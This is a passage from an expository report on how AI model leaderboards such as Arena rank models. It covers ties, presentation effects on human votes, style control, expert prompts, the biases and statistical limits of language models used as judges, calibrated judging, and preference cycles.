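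In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues keep a single list but change its purpose. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, and Bradley-Terry puts a, b and c on top, although these are the minority's three least favorite models. The paper also gives a different set of preferences that produces the same result for every pair, but in which every user's favorite is a, b or c. No method that uses only pairwise totals can distinguish these two populations.

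Their alternative comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A top-k list is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the list is unstable. A stable list would have to include a model that the minority likes.

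To see whether this matters in practice, they simulated users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. With tight clusters, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were both unstable. With moderately loose clusters, only the top five was unstable, and with very diverse users there was no instability. Their own methods were stable in every case.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulation results. It allows the dissatisfied share to reach about 16/k for a single list and about 64/k for a full ranking, so it sets no limit on that share for the first 64 places of a ranking. The method also requires control over which models each user compares and several votes from the same person, so Arena couldn't apply it to its existing votes. It produces only an order, without the score gaps needed to predict a win rate.

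## Ties and voters who cannot tell the answers apart

Judge saturation occurs when the judge (whoever picks the better answer, here a human voter) can no longer tell two strong answers apart. This can happen for two reasons. Sometimes the prompt is so easy that both models answer it equally well, as with a request for the capital of France. At other times one answer is better, but the voter can't check the part that matters, such as a drug dose or a step in a proof. In either case, the voter may declare a tie, guess, or choose the answer that looks better.

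Ties and guesses shrink the rating gap between two models, whether they happen because the prompts are easy or because voters can't check the answers. Users lose nothing by choosing the lower-rated model when the prompts are easy, but they may get much worse answers without noticing when they can't check them.

### Counting ties

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each of three public Arena datasets were ties. (This is a different Tang from the one whose team tested the win-probability curve.) Arena's options are "tie" and "both are bad". SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that Scale AI runs on its own chat service, offers "both good" and "both bad", and Scale AI counts either one as half a win for each model (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). As in chess, counting ties as half-wins narrows the rating gaps,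 by about a third if 35% of votes are ties.

Treating the two kinds of tie alike also discards information. "Both good" on a recipe suggests that the prompt was too easy to separate the models, and "both bad" on a failed proof suggests that the prompt was too hard, yet both votes change the ratings in the same way. If a leaderboard published the share of each every month, outsiders could easily see whether its prompts were becoming too easy. Outsiders still couldn't tell when voters chose "both good" because they had missed an error.

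A rating model can also give ties a parameter of their own. Davidson's formula for chess does this with a weight. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a different version in 1967, in which the judge declares a tie unless the difference between the two performances exceeds a threshold η (the Greek letter eta):

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − (a − b)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + (a − b)))

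The remaining probability is that of a tie. If η is zero, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. For two equally rated models to tie 35% of the time, η has to be 0.73, which is 127 points on the Elo scale.

One threshold for all pairs is probably too simple, since related models tie more often than unrelated ones. A more flexible version gives each model its own number g and sets the threshold for A against B to g(A) + g(B), or builds it from several such numbers per model. This fits the existing votes at least as well as a single threshold, because giving every model the same g gives the single threshold again, but it may not predict new votes better. A high threshold shows only that voters often see no difference between two models, which could be because the prompts are easy, the answers are similar or the voters read carelessly.

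### What makes a tie likely

Tang and colleagues doubted that a tie means the two models are equally good. They went through each dataset in order, predicted each vote from the current ratings as a win, loss or tie, and then updated the ratings. When they skipped the updates after ties, predictions improved, even though they still had to predict the ties. The average gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. For Bradley-Terry on one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

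They then had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If other prompts produce ties 35% of the time, the easiest would produce them about 48% of the time. These are probably largely the same prompts, because a question with one short factual answer is both easy and objective. Above the lowest level, difficulty made no significant difference. It may not matter there, or harder prompts may separate the models better but also leave more voters unable to check the answers, so that the two effects cancel out.

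Across all 106,000 battles in the researchers' largest dataset, closeness in rating hardly predicted ties. Ties were slightly less likely only in the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, where they were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely. The researchers concluded that ties mostly reflect the prompt and that rating systems should take it into account.

The evidence about easy prompts supports this, but the evidence about rating gaps is much weaker than it looks. The table shows how often two formulas predict a tie as the rating gap widens, assuming that equal models tie 35% of the time. The ratings count a tie as half a win.

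| Rating gap | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao and Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 50 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 33% | 32% |
| 200 | 27% | 25% |
| 400 | 14% | 11% |

In Rao and Kupper's formula, a tie means that the voter found the two answers about equally good. But ties barely become rarer until the gap between the two models' ratings is well over 100 points, because single answers vary much more than the models' averages do. A tie can therefore be poor evidence that two models are equally good, even when it is good evidence that their answers are. The small drop in ties that Tang and colleagues saw is about what these formulas would give if the widest gaps were typically 100 to 150 points.

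The gain from ignoring ties may also depend on the rating method. All four systems in the experiment adjust ratings after every vote, which Arena stopped doing in 2023. Leaving out ties spreads the ratings further apart, so an adjustment of fixed size disturbs the order less. This would help Elo most, and Elo did gain the most. The two systems that vary the size of their adjustments gained least. Arena's joint fit makes no such adjustments, so it might gain nothing.

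Rating gaps at the frontier are nearly always below 50 points. If ties were much more common among the top 20 models than among equally close models lower down, closeness in rating couldn't explain the difference. Easy prompts or voters who can no longer tell the answers apart would be likelier explanations.

### What tips the vote

Voters who can't see a difference in substance may still pick a winner. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines how presentation affects such choices, using 127,092 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The researchers left out ties and measured features of the text each voter had seen. They added the differences in these features between the two answers to a Bradley-Terry fit, so each estimate accounts for which models wrote the answers and for the other measured features.

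The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer exceeds its rival on a feature by one standard deviation (a typical difference between two answers). The last column converts this increase to rating points.

| Feature | Odds of winning | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 27 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 18 |
| Length | +8.3% | 14 |
| Headers | +6.8% | 11 |
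| Emoji | +3.3% | 6 |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of about 50 words, a measure almost unrelated to answer length. A difference of one standard deviation in this measure corresponds to a rating difference as large as the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, since two models' average answers usually differ less than two individual answers do. Presentation also adds little to the prediction of single votes. A fit using formatting alone classified 63.5% of the votes correctly, and adding all the other features raised that only to 64.2%.

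Scale AI reports a much larger raw effect of length. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival (roughly 1,500 English words) won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures don't account for the possibility that better models write longer answers. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may take the wait as a sign of careful work.

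If voters fall back on style when they can't judge substance, style should matter most among the strongest models. The French votes don't show this clearly. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the models into three tiers by rating, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% in the bottom tier and 13.5% in the top tier. Headers mattered slightly more in the top tier, while lists helped in the bottom tier but hurt in the top one. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the saturation argument. But the analysis excludes ties, so it leaves out every voter who saw no difference and said so. It also uses the same votes to set the tiers and estimate the style effects.

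Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% after a longer conversation. Perhaps visible cues matter less once a voter has seen more of what each model can do. But users choose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may just involve different people or tasks.

### Correcting for style

Style control is an attempt to remove these effects from the ratings. It adds the differences in style to the usual formula:

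log-odds of A over B = a − b + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ might be the difference in length and s₂ the difference in bold text, and the fit estimates each γ (gamma) from the votes along with the strengths. The ratings then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Suppose A leads B by 50 points, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. With the French estimate for length, style control would attribute 14 of those points to length, reducing A's lead to 36. LMArena includes this extension in its public ranking code.

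The correction can matter more than any sampling error. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. When the correction included all the measured features, 36 of the 116 models in the French data moved at least ten places.

It is hard to tell whether the corrected ranking is better. A long answer may be padded, but it may also be long because it covers everything the user needed, in which case style control takes away credit the model earned. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, and controlling for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with every one. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.72 before any correction, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after controlling for everything.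 The differences between the raw ranking and the one controlled for formatting were within the noise. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the 38 models, so the comparison doesn't test the largest changes.

Separating style from content would require an experiment in which voters see the same answers with formatting added or removed at random. Regression on existing votes can't separate them, and it can't reliably estimate how much each feature contributes when features occur together. For example, the team's estimate for bold text was 27% with no other features included, 19% with other formatting included, and 11% in the full analysis.

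Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. LMArena later added a control for emotional tone because newer models sounded more expressive than older ones. Compar:IA's control covers length and formatting but not vocabulary variety, the strongest feature in the French data. A confident tone or an invented source could also sway voters, and counts of headers and bold words don't capture either.

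The effect of style also varies by type of request. In a rougher analysis by task, bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for advice but no clear difference for translation. A single γ averages over these effects, so it overcorrects for some tasks and undercorrects for others.

### The same models on harder work

If easy prompts are narrowing the score gaps at the top of the leaderboard, harder work should spread the models out. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up on a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's rankings for the week of August 31 to September 6, 2026. Claude Fable 5 led the general list with 1507 points, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505. The gap between first and tenth place was 15 points on the general list, 19 on the list for coding prompts, and 172 on the list for front-end development, where models build web pages.

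Newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the front-end list but wasn't yet in the general top ten, caused some of that spread. But the gaps also widened among models on both lists.

| Model | General chat | Front-end development |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1629 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 | 1762 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 | 1661 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 1489 | 1674 |
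| Qwen3.8 (max) | 1480 | 1670 |

The newer Fable was 3 points behind its predecessor in general chat but 133 points ahead in front-end work, a lead that predicts a 68% win rate. So the two models are not equally good at everything, and at least some voters can tell. A voter in the front-end arena can open the page and click on it, whereas a voter in an ordinary chat usually has to read the code. This may be why coding prompts alone didn't widen the gaps, though building a whole page is also a bigger job than most coding questions.

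The two columns also rank the models differently. Fable 5 is first of the five in general chat and last in front-end work. If easy prompts only compressed the scores, harder tasks would widen the gaps without changing the order. Some of the closeness of the general chat scores must therefore come from averaging over models with different strengths.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found wide gaps in data science as well. Its users upload a dataset and a question, and two models each spend an average of about 12 minutes producing an analysis with code, charts and a written report. After 2,038 votes on 12 models, Claude Opus 5 was 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval of 73 to 196 points.

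DSArena's lack of a tie button doesn't by itself explain the wide gap, because random guesses narrow a gap as much as ties do. The gap grows only if undecided voters lean the same way, and in DSArena they might well lean toward the report that looks more impressive. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures raised a report's odds of winning by 68%, and the same increase in tables raised them by 58%, after accounting for the models and the other measured features. These effects equal 90 and 79 rating points, several times the effect of bold text in the French arena.

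Users could also tick reasons for their choice. Opus 5 had the highest rating among votes marked "more complete" and "better charts", but GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest among those marked "more accurate". In 37 comparisons, one report had the better charts and the other was more correct, as judged by three language models. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them. With so few cases, this result is compatible with chance, but it is no evidence that users were rewarding correctness. Wide rating gaps show that voters have consistent preferences, but not that they can check the work.

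### Expert prompts

Arena has tried to overcome the limits of everyday questions with a separate leaderboard, Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert and general ratings of 139 models, with style control applied to both.

| Model | General | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
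| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The two models were practically level in general chat but 105 points apart on expert prompts, where Opus 4.5 should win 65% of the time. LMArena chose a striking example, since Opus 4.5 gained 85 points from the switch to expert prompts, the most of any of the 139 models. The largest gain in a group that size will owe something to luck, but if every expert rating had a margin of ±15 points, luck alone would produce a largest gain of only about 20 points.

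Typical differences were smaller. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, and the others lost a median of 9. Similarly, in Scale AI's own votes, versions of Claude with extended reasoning beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking. With style control, which also penalizes slow loading, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 26 points below the ordinary one. Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee more votes from experts either. On Arena Expert, the ordinary version of Opus 4.5 gained more than the reasoning version.

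Arena Expert uses harder prompts, and the people who write them probably know enough to check the answers. If the harder prompts alone account for the wider gaps between models, a general leaderboard could include more such prompts. If the gaps depend on the voters' knowledge, ordinary visitors would still fail to separate the models on those prompts. Arena could test this by showing experts and ordinary visitors the same expert-level prompts and answers.

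### Saturated voters or satisfied users

None of this shows whether voters in general chat are missing real differences or whether the top models all serve them equally well. Both probably happen, on different prompts. For a birthday message or a simple recipe, the user's opinion is most of what matters, so two answers that please the user equally are equally good. But a user who asks a medical question may be just as pleased with an answer that contains a dangerous mistake.

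Measuring what users do instead of collecting their votes can also hide differences between the best models. Arena's leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) included a score for whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but this did not raise their score, so Arena changed the score in September 2026.

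A more direct test would be to repeat the fact-checking experiment that Chiang and colleagues ran in 2024, using two current leaders and specialists who can verify the answers. If the specialists split as evenly as the crowd, the models are about equally good on those prompts, but if they choose one model 65% of the time where the crowd splits evenly, the crowd is missing a difference that specialists can see. About 160 battles would be enough to detect a difference that large. For a 55% preference, it would take nearly 400 battles just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the lead.

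Arena could also show some voters two copies of the same answer, one with a wrong figure or a faulty step inserted, and count how often they choose the correct copy. If they choose it only half the time on some prompts, their votes between frontier models on those prompts are unlikely to reflect such errors.

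## Language models as judges of stronger models

Specialists who can check a proof or a drug dose are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about $157 for roughly 60,000 verdicts on Arena battles.

The judge usually reads a request and two unlabeled answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. Because judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first, it then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) found that swapping the answers reversed 30% to 36% of the clear verdicts of three judges. If the judge picks the same model both times, that model wins, and otherwise the result is a tie. These results go into a Bradley-Terry fit just as votes do.

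A judge can also score each answer separately, which takes fewer readings when there are many models. But separate scores may miss subtle differences, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge changes.

### Noise shrinks with more verdicts, but bias doesn't

Suppose voters slightly prefer model A to model B, so that A wins 51.4% of the time and leads by 10 rating points. Now suppose a judge otherwise agrees with the voters but has a bias toward B's formatting that moves 3 verdicts in every 100 from A to B. The judge gives A a win rate of 48.4%, which puts A 11 points behind.

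| Verdicts | Margin of error (percentage points) | Chance that the unbiased judge puts A first | Chance that the biased judge puts A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 61% | 38% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 82% | 16% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

More verdicts make the unbiased judge more reliable, but they only make the biased judge more consistently wrong.

A judge's bias changes the ranking only if it helps some models more than others, and real biases often do. In battles between an Anthropic model and another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5 scored the Anthropic model 10 percentage points higher than voters did, according to Han and Kim. For two evenly matched models, that equals about 70 rating points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored Google's models by 15 percentage points. But judges don't always favor their maker's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 percentage points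 lower than voters did.

In an example from Kargi and Salinas, Gemini 2.5's win rate on ArenaHard was 79% with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from 2nd place to 8th. The stated margin of error was about 2 points in both cases.

### How much a judge can save

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes/no questions using its own answers, 80 of which are correct. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 of the other 20, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 of the other 20. A disagrees with the judge on 5 questions and scores 95. B disagrees on 10 and scores 90, although it is the better model.

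*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this happens whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge itself scored 79%, but its grades ranked the models in the wrong order.

A small set of true labels, such as expert verdicts, can correct the bias:

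estimated score = judge's average score on many answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labeled answers

This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. Extra judge verdicts make the first term very precise, but the precision of the second depends on the number of true labels. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the best possible correction still needs at least a fraction 1 − r² of the true labels that an evaluation without a judge would need.

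Dorner and colleagues' main result is that r² can't exceed one-half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. So using the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge could match the true labels 90% of the time by marking every answer correct, but its verdicts would be uninformative. The table compares this judge with two others that match the true labels equally often. Without a judge, the evaluation would need 1,000 labels.

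| Judge's mistakes per 100 answers | True labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rejects 10 correct answers | 556 |
| Rejects 5 correct answers and accepts 5 wrong ones | 802 |
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 1,000 |

The limit matters most at the frontier, because a new model may well be better than any model available to judge it. The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the evaluators choose at random which answers to label. Comparing the judge with the model also makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. If checking is much easier than answering, or there is enough data to train a specialized judge, a judge can save more labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of them.

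In practice, judges usually saved fewer labels than the limit allows. On MMLU, they saved more than half the labels only when top models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, although judges that gave probabilities did slightly better. On MT-bench, where the labels were experts' choices between two answers, GPT-4 saved almost half the labels for some models but never reached half.

The one-half limit doesn't apply directly to Arena votes between evenly matched models, because each model wins about half the time and a useful judge agrees with voters more often than that. The formula with r² still applies, though. If the judge's mistakes are equally common in both directions, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so a judge would need 85% agreement to halve the number of votes. Kargi and Salinas's eight judges agreed with voters on 72% to 78% of the battles in which both picked a winner, which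 would save only about 19% to 30% of the votes.

### Swapping the judge

Without human labels, people often check a judge's conclusion by using a second judge. Han and Kim tested this practice on 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 between nine models in 33 pairs. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then ran five judges on every battle in both orders.

| Judge | Pairs ordered differently from the voters' ranking (of 36) | Clear conclusions that matched the voters' | Pairs on which more verdicts didn't help (of 23) |
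|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

A random ranking would put about 18 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, so Luna did little better than chance. The third column covers the 23 pairs on which the voters had a statistically clear preference. For example, Opus reached a clear conclusion on 17 of those pairs, and 15 of the 17 conclusions matched the voters' choice.

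For the last column, Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts on each pair. They counted a pair as unresolved if no sample size reproduced the voters' choice at least 95% of the time. On some of these pairs, the judge preferred the model that voters had not chosen, so more verdicts could not help. On others, the win rate may have been too close to 50% for 100 verdicts to be enough.

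These pairs were easier to judge than pairs of frontier models. In each one, voters chose the better model at least 60% of the time. A 60% win rate equals a lead of 70 rating points, far more than separates Arena's top ten.

The good judges did have an advantage over voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts to reproduce the voters' choice on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight of them. A judge that shares the voters' preferences can apply them more consistently than individual voters do.

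Stronger judges did not agree more with voters. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are larger than Haiku 4.5, but they did worse on every measure in the table. Han and Kim suggest that the larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation. If so, their rankings could be better than the voters', but we can't tell from the data because the votes are the only reference. Luna's poor result may be partly due to running with reasoning turned off, but that can't be the whole explanation because Haiku also ran without reasoning.

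Agreement between judges was weak evidence that they were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong. Counting Luna's conclusions only when Haiku or Flash-Lite agreed removed most of the wrong ones, but left conclusions on only 8 pairs. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge.

The three cheaper judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. In battles where none of the three declared a tie, all three picked the opposite answer from the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges could share a bias, or some voters could have been careless. The same two explanations could apply to a September 2026 analysis by Arena, which Han and Kim summarize. When twelve judges unanimously chose one answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

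### When human raters disagree

When people disagree about which answer is better, a judge that agrees closely with their combined opinion may seem more reliable than any of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this using human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program). It measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

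Six people had rated how well each of 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the most disputed half, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40, while GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63. This comparison favors GPT-4 because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant.

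Choosing disputed items also skews the comparison, because an item counts as disputed when these particular raters disagreed about it. Their agreement will therefore be low almost by definition, while the judge had no part in the selection. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo led the human raters by 0.43. To see how much of this lead came from the selection, the team treated one human rating as the judge's and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human "judge" then led by 0.48 for Java programs and 0.39 for Python programs, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo on the same basis.

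Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the comparable human baseline in all nine comparisons. Newer models didn't reliably close the gap: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original judge in at most four of the nine. Even on summaries where all three raters gave the same content score, these models' agreement with the raters was only 0.52 to 0.68.

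These ratings were of single pieces of text about code, so the numbers may not apply to choices between chatbot answers. But the same two errors could easily occur with votes on frontier models, where voters often disagree. A judge that matches the majority on close battles hasn't necessarily judged them better than a person would.

### Scores that bunch near the top

Absolute scores have a ceiling, and judges often score answers close to it. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. On a 10-point scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some of the largest judges also gave the rejected ones an average of 7 to 8. Scores also varied between runs, and even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most common score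 only 70% to 80% of the time.

Because scores clustered near the top of the scale, many were tied. On a 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher for 50% of the prompts and gave both answers the same score for another 43%. A 10-point scale reduced the ties to 27%, but the share of prompts on which the rejected answer scored higher rose from 7% to 12%. GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

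The probabilities a judge assigns to each possible score contain some of the information that ties hide. If a judge gives 70% probability to a score of 8 and 30% to a score of 9, the average is 8.3, which can separate the answer from one that averages 8.1. Using such averages or similar methods improved accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

Showing the judge both answers at once also helps, but strong answers still get similar scores. In Kargi and Salinas's data, the typical score difference on a 10-point scale was 1.54 points between a model from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter, and 0.61 points between two models from the top quarter.

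### The case for calibrated judges

Kargi and Salinas show how to use these small differences instead of turning every one into a full win. Their judges scored both answers on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, in both orders. The researchers averaged the differences into a single number s, then converted it to a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

β (beta) sets how steeply the probability of winning rises with the point difference. It was chosen to make these probabilities match human votes on other models, without using any human votes on the model being rated. With β at 0.5, a 1-point difference counts as a 62% chance of winning and a 6-point difference as 95%, whereas the usual method counts both as certain wins.

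The team tested this on 55 Arena models with eight judges. For each model in turn, they estimated its rating from a judge's scores and compared it with the rating from human votes. The average error fell from 45.9 points to 17.9. It was 13.6 for the best judge and 24.5 for the worst.

The order of the models hardly changed, because the judges had already ranked them much as voters did. The main problem was the rating scale. With full wins, the judges rated the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Judges choose the better model more consistently than voters do, which widens the gaps between ratings.

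Counting every clear verdict as a 75% chance of winning, whatever the score difference, worked about as well, with an average error of 17.5 points. The researchers picked 75% after seeing the results, which gave this method an unfair advantage. Still, the result suggests that most of the improvement came from treating the judge as less certain. A figure near 75% also makes sense because the judges and voters agreed about that often when both picked a winner.

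The correction slightly overshot for the strongest quarter of models, leaving them 24 points too low on average, and the judges' estimates still differed most for these models. It also doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own family of models or fix circular preferences.

Kargi and Salinas also used conformal prediction to calculate an interval around each rating. They measured the judge's errors on models with known human ratings, then made the intervals wide enough to cover about 90% of such errors. Depending on the judge, the typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide. The method assumes that new models resemble the old ones. When the researchers applied the error sizes from one Arena dataset to a newer one, the intervals covered only 71% of the human ratings. Recalculating with newer models raised coverage to 94%, but that requires new human votes. In a separate test on models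 that arrived later, the average error was 25 points.

Some of the 18-point average error comes from noise in the human ratings. Each rating is based on roughly 900 votes, which gives it a margin of about ±20 points. Removing this noise would probably lower the average error by only two or three points. Combining all eight judges reduced the average error to 16 points.

An average error of 18 points is larger than most gaps at the frontier, where 26 points separated first and tenth place in November 2026. If the errors on different models are independent and roughly normal, calibrated ratings would correctly order two models 10 points apart about 62% of the time. For models 50 points apart, this rises to 94%, which is good enough for many decisions during development. Errors that the top models share, such as the 24-point underestimate, would cancel out and improve these odds. But even the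 narrowest of the typical intervals extends 37 points in each direction, more than the gap between first and tenth place.

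## Preferences that do not form a single order

Calibration can make a judge's ratings match voters' ratings, but both assume that preferences fit a single order. In a strict cycle, people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every ranking contradicts at least one of these preferences. In a milder case, the order holds but the win rates don't fit the rating model. For example, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, but the actual rate might be 70%.

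*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a sum that detects both problems. It adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The sum is zero if the log-odds are additive. In the milder case, it is 100 + 100 − 147 = 53 rating points. In a strict cycle, all three terms are positive, so the sum is positive.

### A cycle made of consistent parts

Suppose a third of all prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about medicine, and voters agree completely within each subject.

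| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Medicine | C | A | B |

Suppose voters compare models A, B and C on prompts split equally among coding, medicine and writing. A wins every vote against B on coding and medicine, B wins every vote against C on coding and writing, and C wins every vote against A on writing and medicine. Each model wins 67% of its votes against one rival and 33% against the other, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. The cycle appears even though no voter holds contradictory preferences. Three equal groups of voters, each ranking the models in the order from a different topic, would produce the same cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

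The shares don't have to be equal. The cycle persists as long as each subject accounts for less than half of the prompts. With 40% coding, 35% writing and 25% medicine, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks B first because B wins the most votes in total, even though A beats B head to head.

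This result depends largely on the assumption that all votes within a subject agree. In the next table, votes on each subject instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the rating gap between the best and second models equals the gap between the second and worst.

| Gap between neighbors on each subject | Win rate at each step of the cycle | Direct votes per pair for the margin to equal the lead |
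|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.7% | 21,000 |
| 200 | 53.7% | 700 |
| 400 | 60.9% | 80 |
| Complete agreement | 66.7% | 35 |

The cycle almost vanishes when the gaps are small. A is one step ahead of B on two subjects and two steps behind on the third, and these differences cancel where the win-probability curve is nearly straight. Models with close overall ratings can therefore form a noticeable cycle only if they differ a lot on particular kinds of prompt. Some do, such as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which were level in general chat but 133 points apart in front-end development.

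*Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles of this kind in benchmark results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It compares models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and counts one model as better than another if it wins on at least two of three measures. Each measure ranks the models consistently, but the majority results often form a cycle. The criterion is loose, though, because a whole subject counts as cyclic if any three models form a cycle under any three of the six measures.

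### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language-model judge is inconsistent. They took 20 models' answers to the roughly 800 instructions of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark. The judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order. The team averaged the probabilities it assigned and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

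One of their two measures is the share of instructions on which the judge's three pairwise verdicts about a triple of models are inconsistent. The other compares the judge's probability for each pair with the probability that the other two pairs imply under Bradley-Terry, so it also detects cases where the verdicts are consistent but the probabilities are not. The table gives the share of inconsistent instructions, with and without the band for ties.

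| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-separated models | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| A clear leader and two near-equals | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two near-equals and a weaker model | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Three near-equals | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, near-equal models produced about twice as many inconsistencies as well-separated ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent more than 20% of the time, whichever models it compared. The other measure followed the same pattern. Each row covers only one triple, but when Xu and colleagues tested every triple of the 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo, inconsistency was again highest among closely matched models.

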